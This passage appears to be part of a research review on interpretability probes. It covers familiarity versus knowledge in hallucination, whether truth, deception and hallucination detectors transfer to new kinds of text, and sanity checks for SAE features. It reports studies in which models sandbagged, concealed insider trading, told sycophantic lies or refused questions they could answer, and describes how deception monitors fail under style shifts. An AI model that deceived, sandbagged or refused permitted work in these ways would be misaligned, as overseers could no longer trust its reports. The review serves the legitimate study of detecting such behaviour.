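Even the smallest model distinguishes famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet it makes mistakes about nearly all the famous ones. The scores in the last column are also inflated, because each is the best result from dozens of layers. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels, the same procedure still gave between 0.675 and 0.819, and the probe did worse than this on the 1.5B and 7B models. He calls the 0.929 for the largest model suggestive, since only nine athletes in that comparison had a wrong answer. With so few names, the study can't rule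 out a usable signal of correctness.

Brzezinka gives the example of the footballer Robert Lewandowski, to whom small models attribute a world championship he never won. A hallucination detector based on familiarity would flag the invented name "Roman Lewandowicz" but not the false championship, because Lewandowski's name is familiar.

Comparing several answers to the same question seems to work better for these errors. Brzezinka grouped the five answers by meaning and measured how much they varied, which predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.872. But that test included questions about the obscure and invented athletes, which the models mostly got wrong, so familiarity could account for part of the score. A model can also repeat the same false detail in all five answers.

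A model can contain a fact and still answer wrongly. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found many errors in which they could decode the first token of the right answer from the middle layers, although the model output a different token.

The study gave each Bielik model only one kind of question about each name, so it couldn't test how the signal changes when a harder question is asked about the same name. That would test the Karpathy case more directly. If the activation is the same for questions about a person that a model gets right and those it gets wrong, it tracks the person's familiarity.

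Familiarity is still a useful cue on average. Brzezinka's follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), ranked 1,200 real Polish people and cities by visits to their Wikipedia pages and tested twelve models. In Bielik 11B, the probe's familiarity score rose with popularity, and the share of correct answers rose from 6 percent in the least visited tenth to 68 percent in the most visited tenth. A model that declined questions about unfamiliar names would avoid many errors, but it would still get about a third of its answers wrong in the most visited tenth.

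### Changing how familiar a name seems

The Bielik models have a familiarity signal, but it hardly ever leads them to decline or hedge. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, they declined twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because Google's Gemma-4-12B often declined when given the same questions. It declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Most of those seven had names that seemed less familiar, judging by the model's activations, so the signal may also lead it to decline questions it could answer.

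Brzezinka tested whether familiarity can drive these refusals. He subtracted Gemma's average activation for obscure and invented athletes from its average for famous ones, and steered the model along the difference at layer 30. Steering toward "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for famous athletes from 24 to 100 percent. Steering toward "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73 percent to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them. Random directions of the same length mostly produced garbled text and no refusals, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the result.

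Steering made the names seem familiar without supplying any facts about them, but this does not prove that Gemma's refusals normally depend on the steered direction. Brzezinka steered at every token, including those of the answer, and tested the steering on the same athletes he had used to find the direction. Refusals also depend on the subject. In the larger data set, Gemma refused 52 to 64 percent of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3 percent of the time for cities.

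If the signal measured knowledge well, changing it should help a model decline the questions it would get wrong and answer the rest. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* tested this in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The best SAE feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a linear probe, a difference within the margin of error. Steering with this feature alone did not change how well the model's refusals matched what it knew.

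Ablating 200 features at once, about 0.3 percent of the dictionary, had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than ablating random sets of the same size. Vicentino then had another model grade the answers. On known entities, wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 percent, correct answers fell from 8 percent to zero, and the remaining responses, presumably refusals or evasive answers, fell from 30 to 23 percent. The model answered more often but was not right more often, so the large effect is not strong evidence that the features control when the model should decline.

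Before the ablation, only 8 percent of responses about "known" entities were correct, so recognising an entity was a poor guide to whether this model could answer the questions it received. A comparison with random features can't reveal this, because it shows only that the chosen features have a special effect, which may be harmful.

Signals like these may be more useful in training. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* describes a method that builds the effect of such steering into a model's weights, so that the model answers questions whose answers it has learned and abstains from others. The method targets knowledge of the answer, which the model lacked in the Karpathy case even though the name was familiar.

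## Probes and sparse autoencoder features tested on new kinds of text

A probe can rely on a misleading cue, as can the language model it is applied to. If every true statement in a truth probe's training set has familiar wording, the probe can learn to detect that wording instead of truth, and a test on similar statements won't reveal this. Since 2023, researchers have tested probes for truth, deception, hallucinations and harmful requests on kinds of text that were missing from the training set. Many of these probes did little better than guessing.

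One possible reason is that the training set was too narrow to separate the property from its cues, in which case more varied examples should help. Another is that the language model represents the property differently in each kind of text, so no single direction would let a probe detect it in all of them.

### Four statements about Paris

A probe trained to distinguish true statements, such as "Paris is in France", from false ones, such as "Paris is in Japan", could instead learn to detect how closely the city and the country are associated. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) discusses this possibility.

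In a made-up example, activations have two dimensions. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 3 if the city and country are closely associated and −3 if they aren't. A simple way to fit a probe is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. Here that gives (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6), which has the same direction as (1, 3). The probe's score is the first number plus three times the second.

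| Statement | True? | Activation | Score after training on the first two | Score after training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |

The probe trained on two statements separates them perfectly but gets both negated statements wrong. Its AUROC falls from 1 to 0, worse than guessing, because it scores the false statement, "Paris is not in France", above the true one. That false statement is a mimic for this probe. Training on all four statements removes the problem because the average difference in association between true and false statements is then zero, so association no longer predicts the label.

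The result depends on how strongly the activations represent each property. If truth has strength s and association has strength r, the probe trained on the first two statements has the direction (s, r). It gives the true negated statement a score of s² − r² and the false one a score of r² − s². It therefore ranks the negated statements correctly if s > r, ranks them in reverse if s < r, and can't separate them if s = r. In all three cases, its AUROC on the training statements is 1.

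### Truth probes and negation

Early probes for truth failed in this way. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained a small neural network on a language model's activations to classify statements as true or false, and it worked on subjects that were not in its training set. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) tested such probes on negated statements. Their accuracy fell by roughly 20 percent, according to a review of this work in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025).

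Marks and Tegmark replied with cleaner data and a wider set of tests, using Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their data show that the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability can reverse when the statement is negated. Among plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the 70B model assigned to the text. Among the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the model also assigns a high probability to "France" after "Paris is not in", where it makes the statement false.

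Training on statements together with their negations made the probes transfer better, mostly to other negated statements. Probes also transferred between subjects. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, which shared wording can hardly explain. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text that stated no facts. These probes did worse than chance on data in which likely statements tended to be false, so the truth probes must have used something other than likelihood.

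To test whether the model uses the directions, they also added a probe's direction to the activations for false Spanish translations and measured how far the model moved toward labelling them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true statements. In the 13B model, the difference between averages scored 0.85 after training on city statements and their negations. Logistic regression, another common way to fit a probe, scored 0.33 with the same training data, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. But the direction for likely text scored 0.70, so a large effect isn't strong evidence that a direction represents truth.

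Probes trained on larger models transferred better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise proposes that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe itself.

How well a probe works on new kinds of text also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on plain city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By layer 8, the probes were almost perfect on statements like those in their training set. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, as in the example about Paris. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds.

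Poulis and colleagues explain this change by comparing two directions, one that separates true from false regardless of negation and one that reverses when a statement contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 9 percent. At layer 12 they were about equal, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. The early failure on negation may therefore occur partly because the probe reads the activations before the model has computed how "not" changes the statement.

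A probe trained at a well-chosen layer can still fail on new kinds of text. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the activations enough that probes trained without the question transferred poorly to prompts that included it.

### Truth directions in different tasks

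Azizian and colleagues studied a related property, whether a language model's own answer is correct. They used Qwen 2.5 7B and seven data sets, five with general-knowledge, reading and biology questions and two with mathematics problems. For each data set, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the model's answers, then tested it on the other six.

Probes transferred fairly well among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology or mathematics. The probes' directions also differed, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for the most similar pair of tasks and below 0.5 for most others. When the researchers forced each probe to use only a few coordinates of the activation vector, most pairs of probes shared less than 15 percent of those coordinates.

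The title calls these directions orthogonal, which is too strong for some pairs. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space would have a similarity close to zero. Many of the probes probably share something, but not enough for reliable transfer.

Azizian and colleagues also tried to keep such a probe from accepting more than 30 percent of wrong answers on an unfamiliar task. With an ordinary threshold, it accepted 34 percent on average, and far more on some tasks. Setting the threshold more cautiously reduced this to 9 percent, but the probe then accepted only 24 percent of right answers.

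In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer among simple statements. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with statements covering five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction (where "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true) and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

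The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two sets of lies:

- **Sycophantic lies.** The model first answered a science or mathematics question without any context. It then saw the question again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer. If it switched to the user's answer, the researchers counted this as a lie.
- **Inverted expectations.** The prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counted as the lie, because the user expected a false one.

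These labels are open to dispute, because a model that changes its answer in response to someone with a doctorate in the subject may have changed its estimate instead of hiding it. In the inverted set, a probe that tracks literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, because the labels are reversed. An AUROC of 0.55 suggests that the probe tracked neither literal truth nor honesty there.

Chat training seems to have made the problem worse. Using four of the five kinds of truth, Ying and colleagues found that probes had an AUROC on sycophantic lies of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

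They argue that the usual cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer, because it counts every dimension equally even though activations hardly vary along most of them. Their alternative weights the dimensions by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Two probes with directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.98, so they appear to be opposites. But if activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, the similarity weighted by variance is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. The probes give nearly the same scores because the activations vary so little along the second dimension.

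The weighted measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary one. A strong relationship is partly to be expected, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on those data is nearly perfect, another probe whose scores closely match it must also do well. The measure is still useful for comparing directions, and it suggests that the ordinary cosine similarities reported by Azizian and colleagues may understate the agreement between tasks.

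### Deception probes

A deception probe is meant to detect that a model is misleading someone, which is different from detecting a false statement. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple factual claims and tested them on Llama-3.3-70B's responses in staged situations where the model concealed insider trading, underperformed on purpose (sandbagging) or played a deceptive role. The probes transferred to these situations with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, even though the situations looked nothing like the training claims. But Ying and colleagues found that earlier probes, including this kind, failed on sycophantic lies and inverted expectations.

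Deception probes can also activate on harmless text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* notes that earlier detectors sometimes flagged creative writing as deceptive. It found that the instructions given to the model during training data collection explained about 70 percent of a probe's performance. Matching the instructions to particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration, improved detection by 20 percent on average across ten scenarios.

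*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examined a simpler change, varying the style of the text while keeping the deception the same. It used four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On ordinary text, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. It then tested them on eight other styles, including pirate speech, slang and poetry. According to a published summary of the paper, their average AUROC fell to 0.759 in the 4B model and to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, in the 27B model.

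Training on more styles fixed the problem. Probes trained on ordinary text and four of the styles had an average AUROC of 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B model on the four styles left out of training. So the larger model already represented the difference, but the first probe had relied on something that a change of style disrupted.

The study also concludes that deception does not lie along a single direction, because a probe limited to the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This test is too weak to support that conclusion, since every linear probe reads a single direction and the unrestricted ones were nearly perfect on ordinary text. The test shows only that the direction of greatest variation is not the one that matters.

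According to the summary, system prompts told the models whether to answer honestly, so the probes may have learned to detect an instruction to lie rather than deception itself. Varied styles would help them do that more reliably too. The probes might not activate when a model deceives someone without being told to.

If a probe fails because it relies on superficial cues, removing the dimensions that carry those cues should help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of deceptive responses. It split the training activations into principal components and fitted probes to only a few of them. With well-chosen components, these probes did nearly as well on new data as probes trained on that data.

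Choosing the components is difficult without labels for the new data. In the study, another language model reviewed the examples that activated each component most and least, and judged whether they suggested a general kind of deception. For insider trading, this method closed 78 percent of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the test data, but for sandbagging it closed only 25 percent.

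Training a more powerful detector doesn't solve the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) adjusted the weights of Gemma 3 models to make them answer correctly when asked whether they had lied. They collected lies from open models in 12 settings, such as denying an ability, agreeing with a user's mistake or hiding the real reason for an answer. They trained on half the kinds of lie and tested on the rest.

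On kinds of lie included in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds it was only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Combining several data sets didn't help. The transfer that did occur was between lies that were similar on the surface. For example, training on cases where the model falsely denied that it could read pictures made of text characters helped to detect deliberate mistakes at chess, where the model also claimed to be less capable than it was.

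Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of their examples may not be lies. A model playing a company spokesperson might represent the situation differently while in the role, and a model explaining its answer may have no access to the real cause. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 checked them. But noisy labels can't be the whole explanation, because detectors trained with the same kind of labels scored 0.95 on familiar lies.

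### A hallucination detector that recognises the task

A detector can look successful on a varied data set by recognising which part of it an example comes from. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows this with RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from source material. In RAGTruth, a hallucination is a claim that conflicts with the source or has no support in it. The three tasks are answering questions, summarising, and turning structured JSON data into prose.

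The leading detector, ReDeEP, combines measures of how much a model copies from the source and how much its MLP layers add. For answers by Llama-2 7B, its AUROC was 0.73 on all three tasks together, but only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on JSON. The combined figure can be higher than all three because it is based mostly on pairs of answers from different tasks, and the tasks have very different rates of hallucination.

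In the test set, about 82 percent of the JSON answers contained a hallucination, compared with 35 percent for questions and 34 percent for summaries. With 100 answers per task, a rule that flags every JSON answer and nothing else would flag 82 of the 151 hallucinated answers (54 percent) and 18 of the 149 others (12 percent). The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of the share of positives it flags and the share of negatives it does not flag, so this rule would score (0.54 + 0.88)/2 = 0.71.

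Dubanowska and colleagues tested this rule and measured an AUROC of 0.712, almost as high as ReDeEP's. They also found that a linear probe could perfectly distinguish JSON prompts from the others, so the cue was available in the activations. Success on the combined set is therefore no evidence that a detector picked up anything beyond this cue, though these results don't prove that every detector used it.

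They then applied detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages:

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth, all tasks | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| SAE features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Every detector dropped to about chance level. Transfer was poor even between the question-answering parts of the two collections, which resemble each other, so recognizing JSON can't be the only problem.

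A cue can also mislead both the language model and the detector. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that several kinds of hallucination detector became less accurate as a spurious correlation grew stronger. These correlations lead the model to give wrong answers confidently and consistently, so methods that measure uncertainty detect little.

### False alarms about harmful requests

Researchers can directly observe false activations in probes for harmful requests by removing the harm from a request and keeping its form. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent, keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, a question about making a weapon became one about making bread.

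The classifiers flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless requests, depending on the model and the data. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rephrase two of the rewritten sets without changing their harmless meaning. For the same models, the false alarm rate fell from 64–79 percent to 0–17 percent. The classifiers had evidently responded to the form of the requests, although rephrasing may also have changed other things, such as vocabulary.

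Single words can have a similar effect. The classifiers raised false alarms on 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Harmful training requests tend to share both phrasing and vocabulary, so a classifier can separate them from ordinary questions without representing harm.

### Sparse autoencoder features

SAE features might avoid some of these problems, because an SAE learns its directions without labels. But a researcher still needs labelled examples to choose a feature as a detector, and that choice can depend on a cue in those examples. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* using answerability, which is whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question.

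One study used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 131,000 features for a chat version of Gemma 2. The researchers ran 2,000 SQuAD questions through the model, half of them unanswerable from the accompanying passage. They chose the features whose values at the last token best predicted whether a question was answerable, and fitted only a scale and a threshold for each. At layer 31, the best single features were about 80 percent accurate on other SQuAD questions, while a linear probe was about 90 percent accurate. The probe has an advantage on familiar data because it can adjust every coordinate of its direction to the task.

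Heindrich and colleagues then applied both to four other data sets:

| Data set | What makes a question unanswerable | Transfer from SQuAD at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | A variable has no given value | Several features and the probe did well |
| IDK, short passages | The passage lacks the information | A few features matched the probe |
| Celebrities | The name is invented | A few features did well, the probe badly |
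| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | The passage belongs to another question | The features did badly |

A feature can therefore transfer better than a probe or hardly at all, and its accuracy on SQuAD doesn't predict which. The celebrity questions may measure familiarity rather than answerability, since the answerable ones have famous names.

When the researchers searched each data set separately, they found features that were more than 80 percent accurate, but these were not the ones they had chosen using SQuAD questions. Combining up to five features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not improve on the best single feature for the other data sets. Choosing features with BoolQ questions instead often gave worse results, perhaps because BoolQ's unanswerable questions are all of one narrow kind, in which the question is paired with a mismatched passage.

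The linear probes were also sensitive to the choice of training sample. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten probes on different samples of SQuAD questions. The probes' directions were very similar, but their accuracy on the other data sets varied widely. Small differences between probes can therefore have a large effect on new examples even if they hardly matter on ordinary ones. Rewording the prompt five ways had little effect on either method, so a method that is robust to new instructions may not be robust to a new kind of question.

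### Narrow data or no general direction?

Narrow training data explain several of these failures well. Adding negated statements to the training data improved truth probes, and adding four styles of text made deception probes work on four other styles where they had failed. The added data could not have helped on new kinds of text unless the models represented truth and deception consistently across these changes.

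Work by Ying and colleagues seems to extend this to lies. They trained a single linear probe on all their data, including sycophantic lies and inverted expectations, and it did well on every set. They conclude that a general direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. But the probe had trained on examples of every kind of text they tested it on, so this is much weaker evidence of generality than success on unseen styles would be.

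Suppose a model represents truth in geography along one direction, d₁, and truth in arithmetic along another, d₂, at right angles to it. A probe with direction d₁ + d₂ works on both subjects, because each statement affects only one part of the sum. But the model has no shared representation of truth, and the probe will be useless for biology if truth in biology lies along a third direction at right angles to both. In a model with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can combine many directions that each track truth in one subject.

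Azizian and colleagues found signs that a probe trained on several tasks combines a separate direction for each one. Training one probe on all seven tasks gave about the same results as adding the weights of seven probes trained separately. When they left one task out, performance on it dropped substantially, and no weighted combination of the other six directions matched a probe trained on the missing task. A more complex detector, which could choose among 16 small networks for each input, did no better.

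Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction may be a combination of narrower ones. After removing the directions shared by all or several kinds of text, they still found narrow directions that classified one kind accurately and were near chance on the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along narrow directions increased the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones on factual questions, while steering along the general direction reduced it. The effects were small, but they fit the idea that a probe can read the general direction even if the model doesn't use it.

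The transfer among definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics can't come from adding directions together, because each probe was trained on only one of these kinds of truth. Large models therefore seem to have a fairly general representation of whether a plain statement is true. The evidence for a general representation of deception is weaker. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found strong transfer to several staged situations, but no detector tested so far has worked reliably on every new kind of lie. More varied training works well when the wording, format or style changes. When the kind of deception changes, a probe may need examples of the new kind, which are hard to collect if nobody has noticed it yet.

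## Telling the network's error from the interpreter's

In the earlier example from the comments on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an SAE feature labelled "cat" also activates for raccoons. Several tests can help locate the error. Suppose a language model reads about an animal with whiskers and a ringed tail that comes in through a cat flap at night and eats from a bowl on the kitchen floor. The text never says what the animal is and ends with "The animal was a". The "cat" feature is active at the last token.

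The network may represent the animal as a cat. Or it may keep the two animals apart while the SAE combines them in one feature. The label may be too narrow, if the feature represents something wider, such as small furry animals that enter houses. It is also possible that this layer represents a cat but a later one corrects the mistake, so that the model still answers "raccoon". A different test separates each pair of explanations:

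| Explanations | Test | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Network error or SAE error | Train a probe on texts that name a cat or a raccoon, then apply it to this text | "Cat" points to the network, "raccoon" to the SAE |
| Network error or narrow label | Add the feature's vector to texts about other unnamed animals | If only "cat" becomes likelier, later layers treat the feature as "cat"; if "raccoon" does too, the label is too narrow |
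| Network error or later correction | Read the model's answer | "Cat" means the error reached the output |
| SAE error or narrow label | Train more SAEs from different random weights | A wider property should return with the same boundaries; an SAE error may not |
| SAE error or later correction | Ablate the later layers' contributions one at a time | If the answer changes from "raccoon" to "cat", a later layer was correcting it |
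| Narrow label or later correction | Ablate the feature | If "raccoon" becomes less likely, the feature was supporting the right answer |

None of these tests is conclusive alone. For example, the probe may have learned a cue, and an ablation can put the network in a state that no text produces.

An imperfect cat detector may not make the model's answers worse. The commenter who gave the raccoon example notes that training acts on the whole network. Other components may therefore correct a detector's errors. Another commenter suggests that a network could recognise objects perfectly using components that each respond to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, provided it had enough of them in the right arrangement.

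### What a label leaves out

A label based on a feature's strongest activations describes texts that activate the feature but gives no information about similar texts that don't. Tian, Tian and Hu measured how common such texts are in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). For each feature, they collected 15 snippets that activated it, had a language model write ten similar texts, and calculated the share of new texts that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity. They gave the language model only the snippets, so a bad label couldn't affect the result.

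They tested an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the features they studied, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability. Yet 82 of these (about 6 percent) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

Flaws in the new texts don't seem to explain the failures. Human judges rated 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and they gave the same rating to 83 percent of real examples. But the 6 percent figure doesn't describe the whole SAE, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79 percent of the features they sampled. Some were too rare, and others stopped activating when the researchers shortened the surrounding text.

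Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of poor sensitivity is feature absorption. If an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training for sparsity favours activating only the algebra feature on algebra texts. A "cat" feature could likewise fail to activate on Siamese cats because they have their own feature. Ablating the "cat" feature would then leave the model with another representation of a cat.

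Comparing related features can expose odd boundaries like these. In *DECODE* (2026), a participant found a feature that activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's automatic explanation seemed accurate on its own, and the participant saw that the boundary was arbitrary only when reading the two side by side.

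To check a label, researchers often have a language model use it to predict which texts activate the feature. The label's score depends on which texts they include. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the label "Tom" gets a perfect score despite being too broad. In the study's informal check, about half of the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

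Labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow fail different tests, as *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains. If a model writes new texts from a label that is too broad, many of them won't activate the feature. A label that is too narrow won't match all the texts that activate the feature. The second test could show that "cat" is too narrow, but only if the sample includes texts about raccoons. In a test with 50 active and 50 inactive texts, a single raccoon text would lower the accuracy by one percentage point.

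Deliberately choosing difficult texts helps. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a feature's label on texts that leave the feature inactive but activate another feature with a similar decoder direction. For the label "cat", these might be texts about foxes or kittens.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a neuron's label can depend on the data set, using an older language model. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described people taking objects out of a pocket or bag. Across four data sets, the neurons studied averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

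The four data sets occupied separate regions of the model's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any one direction came from a different region for each data set. Sentences close together in that space tended to have similar meanings. The top sentences from one data set could therefore share a topic even if the direction did not represent that topic elsewhere in the space.

### Checks against chance

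Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions. Both annotators found a pattern in the strongest examples for 82 percent of random directions and 80 percent of neurons, but in only 14 percent of randomly chosen sets of sentences. A clear pattern in a direction's strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a similar check to SAEs. They fixed parts of each SAE at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. The headline scores were close to those of fully trained SAEs:

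| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability result is less damaging than it sounds. It comes from an SAE whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its starting point. The encoder, which determines when each feature activates, was trained without constraints. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. We can therefore learn little about the decoder from the interpretability score, but training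 the encoder does matter to that score.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four kinds of SAE explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth recovered 43 percent. All four recovered mainly the most common features. An SAE trained on texts that rarely mention raccoons may therefore have no raccoon feature and approximate raccoons with "cat" and a few other features.

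An untrained network provides another control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

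Random weights scramble the input but don't necessarily erase it, so a probe may still detect words such as "excellent". *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem for SAEs, which can find features that seem interpretable in untrained models. Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on a trained network and on a copy with random weights. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

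### Interventions that create unusual activations

Interventions may produce activations that no ordinary input would. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this divergence. It can occur even when every coordinate of the new activation comes from a real input. Suppose the activations for a class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the origin.

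They found divergence in three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and swapping learned directions between inputs.

Divergence is harmless if it affects only properties that the computation under study ignores. In the earlier horse example, raising the cow's darkness from 6 to 60 might produce an activation unlike that of any photograph, but the readout would stay at 0.6. The change would therefore be harmless for claims about this readout, but perhaps not for claims about a later layer that uses darkness.

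Grant and colleagues illustrate pernicious divergence with a small circuit. It has three units, which read four activation numbers, h₁ to h₄:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The circuit classifies an input as A if the units add up to more than zero, and otherwise as B. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the intervention adds this vector to both B activations.

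| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1, changed | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B2, changed | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding the vector turns both Bs into As, but B1 changes class only because of unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. The result therefore doesn't confirm that the vector represents the difference between the classes. Adding a "cat" vector to a raccoon text could likewise produce the answer "cat" through a mechanism that texts about cats never activate.

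The effects of such a change may also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, a number from the context can produce a third class, C. This number must exceed 1.25 to produce C for the natural activations, but only 0.75 for the changed B1. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

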